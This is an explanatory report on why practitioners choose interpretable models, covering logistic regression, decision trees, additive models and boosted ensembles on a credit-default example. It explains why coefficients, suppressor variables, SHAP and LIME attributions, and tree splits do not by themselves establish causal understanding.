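# Why practitioners choose interpretable models, and whether interpretability amounts to causal understanding

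## Interpretable models, opaque models and the two kinds of question asked of them

A predictive model is a rule that takes known facts about a case, called features, and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a patient will survive an illness. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace the practice of building such rules from data to Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet, who used linear regression in the early nineteenth century. An interpretable model is one that a person can understand by reading the model itself. An opaque model, or black box, is too large or complicated for that. People who ask for an interpretable model often also hope to learn from it about the world, such as what makes borrowers default or what keeps patients alive.

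### One loan problem, four models

*Classification*, a chapter of a statistics textbook (James, 2013), uses a simulated set of 10,000 credit-card holders, about 3% of whom default, or fail to pay what they owe. The task is to estimate a new cardholder's risk of default from three features: card balance, yearly income, and whether the holder is a student. All four models below come from supervised learning, in which a program uses past cases with known outcomes to look for the rule whose predictions come closest to those outcomes.

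The shortest model is a linear formula. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual version is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log odds of default, that is, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -10.869 + 0.00574 \times \text{balance} + 0.003 \times \text{income} - 0.6468 \times \text{student}$$

Balance is in dollars, income is in thousands of dollars, and student is 1 for a student and 0 for a non-student. The three multipliers are the coefficients, and the fitting program picks the values that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. For a student who owes $1,500 and earns $40,000, the sum is −2.79, which corresponds to a risk of 5.8%. A non-student with the same balance and income has a risk of 10.5%.

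A decision tree replaces the sum with yes-or-no tests, called splits. Here is a tree with three splits for the same task, with invented thresholds and risks:

```
Balance above $1,400?
├─ no:  risk 1%
└─ yes: Balance above $1,900?
        ├─ yes: risk 60%
        └─ no:  Student?
                ├─ yes: risk 10%
                └─ no:  risk 18%
```

The student from before follows the path yes, no, yes and ends at 10%. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) describes the classic greedy method for fitting a tree. The program tries thresholds on every feature, keeps the split that best separates defaulters from the rest, and repeats the search inside each group. It never reconsiders an earlier split, so a better tree of the same size may exist.

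An additive model keeps the sum but gives each feature a curve in place of a single coefficient:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + f_1(\text{balance}) + f_2(\text{income}) + f_3(\text{student})$$

The curve for balance might stay flat up to $1,000 and then climb steeply. An analyst can plot and read each curve separately. One common program starts with crude curves and adjusts each in turn to reduce the error left by the others. In the basic form of the model, the balance curve has to be the same for students and non-students, which helps make it easy to read.

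The boosted ensemble is also a sum, but of trees. The program fits one tree, fits another to reduce the remaining error, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, fitted ensembles of 300 to 500 trees to a public data set of 32,581 loan applications. In the largest, each of the 500 trees could be eight splits deep, with up to 256 endpoints, and nobody reads a model that size. Boosted ensembles are attractive because they are accurate. Given one random defaulter and one random repayer, a boosted ensemble assigned the defaulter the higher risk about 94% of the time, compared with 87% for logistic regression.

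### Reading a model, and explaining it afterwards

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can work through the model's whole calculation from its inputs in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and step has a meaning of its own, as "balance above $1,400" does. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton contrasts linear models, whose fitting provably reaches a unique solution, with deep neural networks, whose training had no such guarantee.

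A model can be transparent in one of these senses but not in another. A linear model with a thousand features still has a unique solution, but nobody will work through it by hand. A large decision tree may be impossible to take in as a whole even though each path through it is short. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor trees are inherently interpretable, and that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

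Analysts use post-hoc explanation for opaque models, applying a separate method to explain the finished model's output. LIME, a popular method, fits a small linear model to the opaque model's outputs for inputs close to a single case. SHAP divides a prediction among features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Both methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the credit for the prediction.

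The loan formula gives an example of such shares. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for a linear model, one version of the Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. In the data summarised in *Logistic Regression*, an online course text, cardholders owe $835.40 and earn about $33,500 on average, and 29% are students. For the student who owes $1,500, the shares are +3.81 for balance, +0.02 for income and −0.46 for student status. Adding these to −6.16, the log odds at the averages, gives −2.79 again. A boosted ensemble has no coefficients to multiply, so general-purpose software estimates the shares by running the model many times on altered inputs.

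That estimate depends on the choices made in producing it. Pratama and Tseng combined four boosted ensembles with a neural network and explained the combined system with both SHAP and LIME. The two methods' lists of the ten most important features had eight in common but ranked them differently, and the feature that LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) complain that review articles fail to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. Rudin's case against opaque models in high-stakes decisions draws on the failures of post-hoc methods.

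### What people want interpretability for

Lipton argues that people ask for an interpretation when they have an aim that accuracy on held-out cases does not measure. He finds five such aims in the literature.

Trust is the vaguest reason for choosing an interpretable model. If trust means confidence that the model predicts well, good test results are enough and nobody needs to look inside the model. Trust can also mean confidence that the model serves the real objective. A city might accept that a crime forecast is accurate and still worry that it sends more police to neighbourhoods that were already over-policed. Researchers also hope for causal insight, so they examine regressions for hypotheses to test, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer.

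An often-cited medical case illustrates why people want models that transfer to new settings. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might withhold the treatment that had kept their risk low.

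Lipton also lists information as an aim. A diagnostic model can help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if this reveals nothing about how the model works. The last aim is fair decisions. An accuracy figure does not show whether a score that predicts reoffending discriminates by race, and a person who wants to contest a decision needs reasons that could be shown to be false.

### Why the model gave this answer, and why the world is so

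Suppose the bank turns the student down and the student wants to know why. An explanation of the model would identify the inputs and the coefficients or splits that produced the output. An explanation of the world would cover why people in that position default, or what would prevent it. Watson (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics*, calls these model-level and system-level explanations and warns that researchers often leave it unclear which they are after. A model can use clouds to predict rain or rain to predict clouds, for example, even though the clouds cause the rain.

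The two explanations also require different assumptions. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned need not suppose that the model is right. A biologist who wants to know what produces a disease has to suppose that the prediction is at least roughly correct, and has to make assumptions about how the variables depend on one another, some of which no data may be able to test. (Watson has also argued that all interpretable machine learning is causal inquiry, the study of models included.)

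Credit scores illustrate the difference. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. This raises their score but not their ability to repay. "Your debt ratio was too high" can therefore be a correct explanation of the score but poor advice on how to become solvent.

Chen and colleagues showed that the better method of attribution depends on which explanation a person needs. They compared two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features, so a feature that the model doesn't use gets no credit. The observational version keeps the correlations, so an unused feature can get credit if it is correlated with one that the model uses. On data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they simulated applicants resetting their top-ranked features to the average, and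 following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much further. They then used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking identified more of the 40. They call the interventional approach "true to the model" and the observational approach "true to the data". Even an explanation that is true to the data doesn't establish causes, since credit spread over a group of correlated genes can help a laboratory choose what to test but doesn't show which gene affects the drug response.

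### Seeing a value and setting it

An explanation of the world has to support claims about what would happen if somebody changed something. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, while an observation only finds that it has that value. A thermometer reading of 30 degrees is good evidence that a room is warm, but raising the reading by holding a match under the thermometer does not warm the room. In standard notation, P(Y given X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be x, and P(Y given do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x.

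The two can differ because of a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together although neither causes the other. Molnar and colleagues offer wet ground as an example. It helps to predict tomorrow's rain, because today's weather influences both. Some invented numbers show the size of the gap. Out of 1,000 days, let 300 be rainy, with wet ground on 270 of them, and let sprinklers wet the ground on 70 of the 700 fair days. Let rain follow 60% of rainy days and 20% of fair ones. Of the 340 days with wet ground, 176 have rain the day after, or 52%. Now hose the ground every day, whatever the weather. Rain follows on 180 of the rainy days and 140 of the fair ones, 320 in all, or 32%. With today's weather written as z, the two calculations are:

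$$P(Y \mid X=x) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

They differ only in the last factor. Wet ground that someone merely observes is a sign of a rainy day, and wet ground from a hose is a sign of nothing. (The lower formula holds here because today's weather is the only confounder.)

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Salty food makes people drink by making them thirsty, so thirst is the mediator. In the pneumonia case, the mediator is the aggressive treatment. The card data probably contain one too. Students tend to carry higher balances, and higher balances go with default. James calls this pattern confounding, but being a student is more likely to cause card debt than the reverse, so balance is better read as a mediator.

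In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) built small artificial systems in which they knew every cause, fitted a boosted ensemble to data from each, and compared each feature's SHAP importance with the effect of intervening on it. SHAP rated a feature caused by the outcome as important, although changing that feature would not affect the outcome. It rated a real cause that acted only through a mediator as unimportant, because the mediator already provided the information needed for prediction.

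Something similar seems to have happened in Pratama and Tseng's loan data. A past default was among the leading predictors in their logistic regression but ranked sixteenth of seventeen features in the combined system. They attribute the low rank to the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects the applicant's credit history. A refusal letter based on the attributions would leave out the past default. It would describe the model accurately but give the applicant the wrong idea of what had counted against them.

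Many post-hoc methods change an input and watch the output, which is an intervention on the model, not on the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) hold that the resulting difference in output is an association unless further conditions are met. A readable model does not, by itself, show what causes the outcome either. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Molnar and colleagues fitted a linear formula to data from a simulated system with five features. The formula accounted for 94% of the variation in the outcome, and all five coefficients were close to 0.33 in size, although three of the features do not cause the outcome.

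## What a coefficient says

In general form, with coefficients w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, a linear model is

$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Raise one feature by one unit, leave every other input as it is, and the output changes by exactly that feature's coefficient. The rest of the sum cancels:

$$f(x_1 + 1, x_2, \dots, x_n) - f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = w_1$$

The starting values cancel as well, so the change is the same for every case. Lipton contrasts this with the saliency map, a post-hoc method that marks the pixels that most influence an image classifier's output. The map applies to only one image, and changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

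A coefficient in a linear model gives the change in the prediction when its feature increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed. This follows from the model's arithmetic, so it would hold even if someone had picked the coefficients at random. Readers go wrong when they take the coefficient as a measure of how much the feature matters or how closely it is associated with the outcome.

### Units and odds

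In the loan formula, the coefficient is 0.00574 for balance and −0.6468 for student status. The second is more than a hundred times the size of the first, but a unit of balance is one dollar, while a unit of student status is the difference between a non-student and a student. An extra $113 on the card is enough to cancel the effect of being a student. If the bank recorded balances in thousands of dollars, the balance coefficient would be 5.74 and every prediction would stay the same.

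The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that a coefficient gives the change per standard deviation. This puts the features on a shared scale, but the scale depends on who is in the data. If balances have a standard deviation of $500 at one bank and $250 at another, the same coefficient of 0.00574 per dollar becomes 2.87 at the first and 1.44 at the second. Comparing realistic differences between people is often clearer. In the loan formula, $1,000 more debt adds 5.74 to the log odds, while $40,000 more income adds 0.12.

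Log odds are hard to think in, so analysts usually convert them. Adding w to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^w. A coefficient of 0.693 therefore doubles the odds, since e^0.693 is 2. The effect on the risk depends on where the risk started:

| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
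| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |

Doubling the odds roughly doubles the risk only when the risk is small. The student coefficient changes the log odds of default by a constant amount, which multiplies the odds by 0.52, but the change in risk varies widely. For someone who earns $40,000 and owes $1,000, the risk falls from 0.66% to 0.35%. For someone with the same income who owes $2,000, it falls from 67% to 52%.

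A logistic coefficient also depends on which other features are in the formula, even if they are uncorrelated with the feature it belongs to. Suppose that an exposure raises the risk of an illness from 10% to 50% in one half of a population and from 50% to 90% in the other half, and that exposure is equally common in both. Within each half the odds go up ninefold, so a model that includes a feature for which half a person is in gives the exposure a coefficient of 2.20. Across the whole population the risk goes from 30% to 70% and the odds go up 5.4-fold, so a model without that feature gives a coefficient of 1.69, which is also correct. A linear model of the risk itself would give the exposure the same coefficient either way, because the exposure adds 40 percentage points in each half and 40 overall.

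### Features that move together

Freakonometrics' *The myth of interpretability of econometric models*, a post on a statistics blog, simulates the number of insurance claims made by 100,000 drivers. Each driver's number of claims depends on a hidden risk factor. The insurer sees two features, the driver's age and how far south the driver lives. Each is the hidden factor plus a little noise, and the two features have a correlation of 0.98.

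A model with age alone gives age a coefficient of 0.979, and a model with location alone gives location the same coefficient. The two models fit equally well, and once either feature is in the model, the other explains no detectable part of the remaining error. An actuary could tell a plausible story about older drivers or about dangerous southern roads, but could not tell from the data which was right. With both features in the model, the coefficients are 0.493 and 0.494, so the weight on age has halved although nothing about the drivers has changed.

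If the two features were exact copies, only the sum of their coefficients would affect the predictions, which would be the same with coefficients of 0.98 and 0, 0.49 and 0.49, or 2.98 and −2. With near copies, the sum can be estimated much more precisely than the individual coefficients. In the simulation, the standard error of the age coefficient is 0.011 when age is alone and 0.062 when location is also in the model. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so with 1,000 drivers the latter would be about 0.62, which is larger than the coefficient. In about four out of ten such samples, one of the two coefficients would be negative. The model would still predict claims reasonably well, but the actuary might conclude from it that age, or living in the south, makes drivers safer.

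Analysts often add a penalty on large coefficients, and the penalty also affects the split. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and set the others to zero. The elastic net adds a penalty on their squares and spreads the weight over the group. Chen and colleagues compared the two on their gene data and found that the elastic net spread credit among correlated genes without any help from the explanation method. A gene's coefficient of zero may therefore reflect the penalty more than the biology. (In the insurance simulation, the lasso either kept both features or dropped both.)

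When features are correlated, adding one to a model can also reverse the sign of another's coefficient. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Suppose that vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young, and that 900 of 1,000 old people and 100 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated. Then 92 of the 1,000 vaccinated people get flu, compared with 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A model without age gives vaccination a positive coefficient, and a model with age gives it a negative one. Age is a confounder here, but a reader could not tell that from the first model.

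### When the other features cannot stay fixed

Some formulas contain features that cannot change separately. Suppose a model of medical costs includes both age and age squared:

$$0.10 \times \text{age} - 0.001 \times \text{age}^2$$

A person's age can't change without its square changing too, so the 0.10 coefficient on age doesn't by itself describe any possible change in a person. With both terms included, going from 30 to 31 adds 0.039 to the output, and going from 60 to 61 subtracts 0.021.

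A product of two features, which statisticians call an interaction, causes a similar problem. Take a loan formula with these invented terms:

$$0.005 \times \text{balance} - 1.9 \times \text{student} + 0.001 \times \text{balance} \times \text{student}$$

The student coefficient of −1.9 is the gap between students and non-students when both owe nothing. The gap is zero at a balance of $1,900, and at $2,500 students are the riskier group. Someone who read the coefficient alone could wrongly conclude that students are much safer borrowers.

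Credit scoring raises the same difficulty. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The features include yes-or-no indicators for ranges of values, such as ranges of the debt ratio. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to the log odds of default for one or two late payments and 1.1 for three or more, with no late payments as the baseline. Raising the second indicator from 0 to 1 while the first stays at 1 would put the borrower in both ranges, which is impossible. For a borrower who moves from the first range to the second, the sensible reading is the difference between the two coefficients, 0.7.

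Practitioners engineer features to improve predictions, and Lipton argues that linear models often need heavily engineered ones to match deep networks, which work on raw or lightly processed inputs. In Lipton's work with colleagues on clinical records, linear models came close to recurrent neural networks only by losing decomposability, because the engineered inputs no longer had plain meanings. Lipton still grants that linear models have the better track record in studying nature, but knows of no theoretical reason this must be so.

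These problems get worse with many features. With 1,000 features, a coefficient describes a change in one while the other 999 stay fixed, and the data may not contain two cases that match on those 999. If there are more features than cases, the data do not determine the coefficients. With 1,000 genes and 200 patients, an analyst can generally set 800 coefficients to any values and still solve for the other 200 so that the formula reproduces every patient's outcome exactly. Which of these solutions the program reports depends on its penalty.

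### A useful feature with no relation to the target

The coefficient of a feature can be large even though the feature is unrelated to the target. Such a feature is called a suppressor, and psychologists were discussing it by the 1940s. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave a minimal example from brain recording. One sensor picks up a brain signal s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

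$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The task is to estimate s. Let s and d be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For weights w₁ and w₂, the average squared error is

$$E\left[(s - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2\right] = (1 - w_1)^2 + (w_1 + w_2)^2$$

Both terms are zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so the best model is x₁ − x₂, which subtracts the heartbeat and recovers the signal perfectly. If s is 1 and d is 2, the sensors read 3 and 2, and the model returns 1. The two sensors get weights of equal size, even though the first alone could account for only half of the variance in s and the second alone could account for none of it, since the covariance of x₂ with s is zero by construction.

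The misleading weight can also be positive and larger than the weight on the informative feature. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differed in their average on x₁ but not on x₂, and the noise in the two features was negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gave x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Including x₂ improved the classifier's output, which had a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone.

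Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction, now known as Haufe's transformation. For a model with a single output, it multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features and divides by the variance of the output. In the heartbeat example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, their covariance is 1, and the output has variance 1, so the division changes nothing:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 - 1 \\ 1 - 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

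The transformation gives the covariance of each feature with the model's output. The second sensor has a covariance of zero because the model has completely removed the heartbeat from its estimate. In the other example, the transformation also gives a vector proportional to (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the transformed vector a pattern. The filter shows how to combine the measurements to recover the signal, while the pattern gives the strength and direction with which the signal appears in each measurement. An engineer building a device for a paralysed patient to control by brain activity needs the filter. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because using the filter might lead them to remove healthy tissue under the second sensor. When the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the two vectors are proportional and the weights can stand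 in for the pattern, but Haufe and colleagues add that real brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition.

Zero weights can mislead too. If we add a third sensor, x₃ = s + e, where e is independent noise, the best weights are (1, −1, 0), because x₁ − x₂ already recovers s without error. But x₃ has the same covariance with the signal as x₁, and the pattern is (1, 0, 1). Chen and colleagues found a real case in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and left out body mass index. Body mass index still received credit under the observational version of the Shapley value, because it was correlated with features in the model. They note that a model could depend in the same indirect way on a sensitive feature that its makers had deliberately excluded.

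Neuroscientists regularly use this transformation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applies it to linear models of magnetic brain recordings because the raw weights can be nonzero for sources that carry no relevant signal but help cancel correlated noise. The study interprets only the size of the transformed values because arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labelled, can still affect their signs.

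### Attribution methods and suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested whether post-hoc methods do better than raw weights. They used 100 synthetic data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right corner was useful only for cancelling the disturbance in the upper left. They fitted logistic regressions, which were almost perfectly accurate at the strongest signal, and applied a range of attribution methods to them.

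Each method's score was how often it ranked a pixel that carried signal above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. LIME levelled off near 0.6, as did permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy drops when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. SHAP did moderately well, and Haufe's transformation came close to a perfect score. Some methods, including permutation importance, gave much more credit to the upper right corner, which had no signal, than to the lower left, where signal was the only thing of note.

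*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) then derived formulas for how the methods treat two features, one informative and one a suppressor. The heartbeat example illustrates most of its results. LIME fits a linear model to a model that is already linear, so it returns weights proportional to (1, −1). Shuffling x₂ raises the average squared error from 0 to 2, which is worse than ignoring both sensors and always guessing the average. For readings of 3 and 2, the interventional Shapley values are 3 and −2. If s and d follow the same distribution, the observational values are 1.25 and −0.25, so even the version that is "true to the data" gives the heartbeat sensor a nonzero value.

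Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the decision, have the same problem. If the model's decision changes when its output reaches zero, the nearest point to (3, 2) where this happens is (2.5, 2.5). The explanation would therefore include raising the heartbeat sensor's reading, which would not affect the brain signal. The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero were those that suitably accounted for the correlations in the data. They included Haufe's transformation and plots of the average prediction among cases that share a given value of a feature.

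These tests depend on how importance is defined. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, so a method that reported the weights (1, −1) exactly would score lower. They chose this definition because they think people who hear that a feature is "important" usually assume such an association. They concede that nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice, and that this probably differs between fields.

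The definition has its own weakness, because variables can carry information together that none of them carries alone (*cc-Shapley*, 2026). Suppose the target is positive when two independent signals have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. Each signal is useless alone, but together they determine the target. A measure that compares each signal with the target separately would score both as unimportant.

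Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) addressed this kind of problem in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* with a method called PatternLocal. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one case, such as LIME's. It then applies a version of Haufe's transformation to that approximation, using real training cases and weighting nearby ones more heavily. They tested it on the two-signal problem with a disturbance d added to one signal and subtracted from the other, and with d itself as a third feature. LIME, the model's gradient and a form of SHAP all gave the third feature substantial credit. PatternLocal gave it almost none, while still crediting the other two.

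Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64-by-64 images in which small block shapes determined the class and the background noise was either independent or correlated between pixels. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the two non-linear tasks. But in the hardest setting, where the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, it did no better than two simple edge-detection filters, and sometimes worse, even though the filters do not use the model. The filters did poorly on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges. In all these comparisons, Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings against the known correct answer, which is not available in real applications. PatternLocal also needs enough training data near the case in question, and inputs that line up from case to case, which is usual for medical scans but not for everyday photographs.

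### Whether the weight of −1 is a mistake

Still, the coefficient −1 correctly describes the model. If x₂ increases by one and x₁ stays the same, the output falls by one. If the second sensor breaks and reads zero, the output becomes s + d and the average squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is as bad as always guessing the average. An engineer needs to know that the model depends on this sensor, and the pattern (1, 0) doesn't show this. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that most uses of explanation are about the model itself and so call for attributions that are true to the model. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging.

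The weight also describes the data correctly, provided the reader keeps the condition "with x₁ fixed". Among cases where x₁ is 3, a case with x₂ = 1 has a signal of 2, and a case with x₂ = 2 has a signal of 1. *cc-Shapley* treats this as collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, and the causes of x₁ are s and d. They are independent overall, but among cases with the same x₁, more of one must mean less of the other. It is a mistake to drop the condition and conclude that the second sensor picks up the signal, or that a stronger heartbeat weakens the signal.

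When the heartbeat actually gets stronger, both sensors rise and the output doesn't change. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Their practical case is hiring. Suppose members of one group score five points lower on a test for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job, and the model adds the five points back. Group membership then has a non-zero coefficient because the model is removing the group's influence on the result. An auditor who saw only the coefficient might order its removal, which would bring the disadvantage back. The same coefficient could also come from a model that favours the group unfairly.

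*Feature salience* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in images. A model that gives weight to a watermark may have learned it as a shortcut, because the watermark happened to appear mostly on images of one class, or may be subtracting it as a nuisance. The first model is likely to fail on images without watermarks, while the second may do just as well on them. Feature attributions alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

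Suppose a household's income and spending are independent, each with variance 1, and the target is the amount it saves. The best weights are (1, −1), the same as for the two sensors. The covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the output has variance 2, so Haufe's transformation returns (0.5, −0.5). Spending keeps a negative value, equal in size to income's, and it really is associated with lower savings. The coefficients are the same in both cases, so to tell which one holds, a reader has to look at how the features vary together in the data or know how the data came about.

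## What a tree split says

A decision tree has no coefficients, so a reader has to learn from the features it tests, the thresholds it uses and the order of the tests. All of these depend on how a program grew the tree.

### How a program grows a tree

*ML Interpretability* (Räz, 2022) describes CART (classification and regression trees), a standard version of the greedy method. The program tries every possible cut on every feature. If 100 cardholders all have different balances, there are 99 places to cut on balance alone. For each cut, the program uses the average outcome on each side as that side's prediction and adds up the squared errors. It keeps the cut with the smallest total, then searches each new group in the same way.

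Suppose that 50 of 100 cardholders defaulted. The best place to cut on balance is $1,400, and the best place to cut on utilisation, the share of the credit limit in use, is 70%. The two features are closely correlated:

| Balance | Utilisation | Cardholders | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 47 | 38 |
| high | low | 3 | 2 |
| low | high | 3 | 1 |
| low | low | 47 | 9 |

If a default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, the squared errors in a group of n people with a default rate of p add up to np(1 − p). Before any split, the total is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. Splitting on balance gives two groups of 50, with 40 and 10 defaults. Each has an error of 8, so the total falls to 16. Splitting on utilisation gives two groups of 50 with 39 and 11 defaults, and the total falls only to 17.16, so the program splits on balance.

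Without a limit, the program can keep splitting until the tree fits the training data perfectly, which usually makes the tree worse at predicting new cases. CART grows the tree to a set size and then prunes it, removing splits that reduce the error too little to justify the added complexity. The analyst chooses or tunes the minimum reduction required.

A split is the cut that most reduced the remaining error among the cases that reached it. The loan tree at the start of this report tests for student status only among people who owe between $1,400 and $1,900. A reader can't infer from that split that students are safer borrowers at other balances, or that student status makes no difference there.

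### Features the tree leaves out

After splitting on balance, the program searches each group for the next split. Splitting the high-balance group on utilisation would reduce its error only from 8 to 7.94, and splitting the low-balance group would reduce its error by the same amount. Pruning would remove either split, so the finished tree tests only balance.

Utilisation is related to default, although someone reading this tree might conclude otherwise. A tree with utilisation alone would reduce the error by 7.84, compared with 9 for balance. Statisticians call it masking when a tree omits an informative feature because it has already split on a correlated one. A linear model without a penalty would probably have given some weight to both utilisation and balance.

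Räz lists the automatic selection of "salient" features among the properties that make trees interpretable. This selection does make trees shorter, but a feature's absence shows only that it added too little once the program had made the other splits.

### The feature at the top

The top split can also use a less important feature, because the program chooses it by looking only one step ahead and some features are useful only in combination. Suppose that in 100 cases the outcome is yes when two signals have the same sign and no when they differ. Each signal alone leaves the odds at 50–50, so splitting on either one doesn't reduce the error. Suppose also that a third feature is weakly related to the outcome, with 30 yeses among the 50 cases that have it and 20 among the 50 that don't. Splitting on that feature reduces the error from 25 to 24, so the program puts it at the top.

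If the program keeps splitting, it can test both signals under each branch and get every case right. The tree then has seven splits, although splitting on the first signal and then on the second under each branch would have taken only three. The feature at the top doesn't affect any prediction, because the two signals determine the outcome in both of its branches.

### Small changes in the data

Changing two of the 100 cardholders' records is enough to produce a different tree. Suppose one defaulter with a high balance and low utilisation repays instead, and one repayer with a low balance and high utilisation defaults. Utilisation now separates 40 defaults from 10 and balance separates 39 from 11, the reverse of the original figures, so the program grows a tree that tests only utilisation. The old and new trees make the same prediction for 94 of the 100 people, but they seem to be different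 accounts of who defaults.

*Boosted decision trees* (2022), a paper on trees in physics, warns that a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree and complicate the physical interpretation. With enough data the different trees perform equally well, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes the practical difficulty this causes in health care, where a hospital often starts with few patients and retrains its model as records accumulate. The new tree may look very different from the one its doctors had learned to use.

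*Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) compares greedy methods with one that optimises the whole tree, using trees that predict how long patients survive. In simulations, the optimised trees were only slightly more stable across samples, and small errors in the training measurements affected both kinds of tree in similar ways. A stable tree can still predict badly. For example, a greedy tree may have the same single split in every sample when three levels are needed to fit the data.

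Räz sets instability aside, arguing that a person can fully understand a given tree even if slightly different data would have produced another. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain the model, but instability is a serious problem for explaining the world, because in the example two records out of 100 determine whether a reader comes away thinking about balances or credit limits.

### Paths with unnecessary tests

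The path from the top of a tree to a prediction can contain tests that the prediction didn't need, even though the path looks like a ready-made explanation. Suppose a clinic refers a patient to a specialist if any of ten warning signs is present. A tree for this rule checks the signs in order and refers the patient as soon as it finds one. A patient who has only the tenth sign goes through all ten tests, although that sign alone guarantees a referral.

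The tenth sign is a sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that fixes the model's output whatever values the other features take. In symbols, a set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z$$

where the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take theirs from z. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that no tree-growing program can avoid the problem for a rule of the form "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₙ". Whatever order the tests come in, a tree that is right about every input must have a path with n tests and a sufficient reason of one feature. The path can therefore be longer than necessary by any factor, given enough features.

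They also examined a tree from a program that searches for provably optimal sparse trees, which balance accuracy against size:

```
x1?
├─ yes: 1
└─ no:  x2?
        ├─ yes: x4?
        │       ├─ yes: 1
        │       └─ no:  x5?
        │               ├─ yes: 1
        │               └─ no:  0
        └─ no:  x3?
                ├─ no:  0
                └─ yes: x4?
                        ├─ yes: 1
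                        └─ no:  x5?
                                ├─ yes: 1
                                └─ no:  0
```

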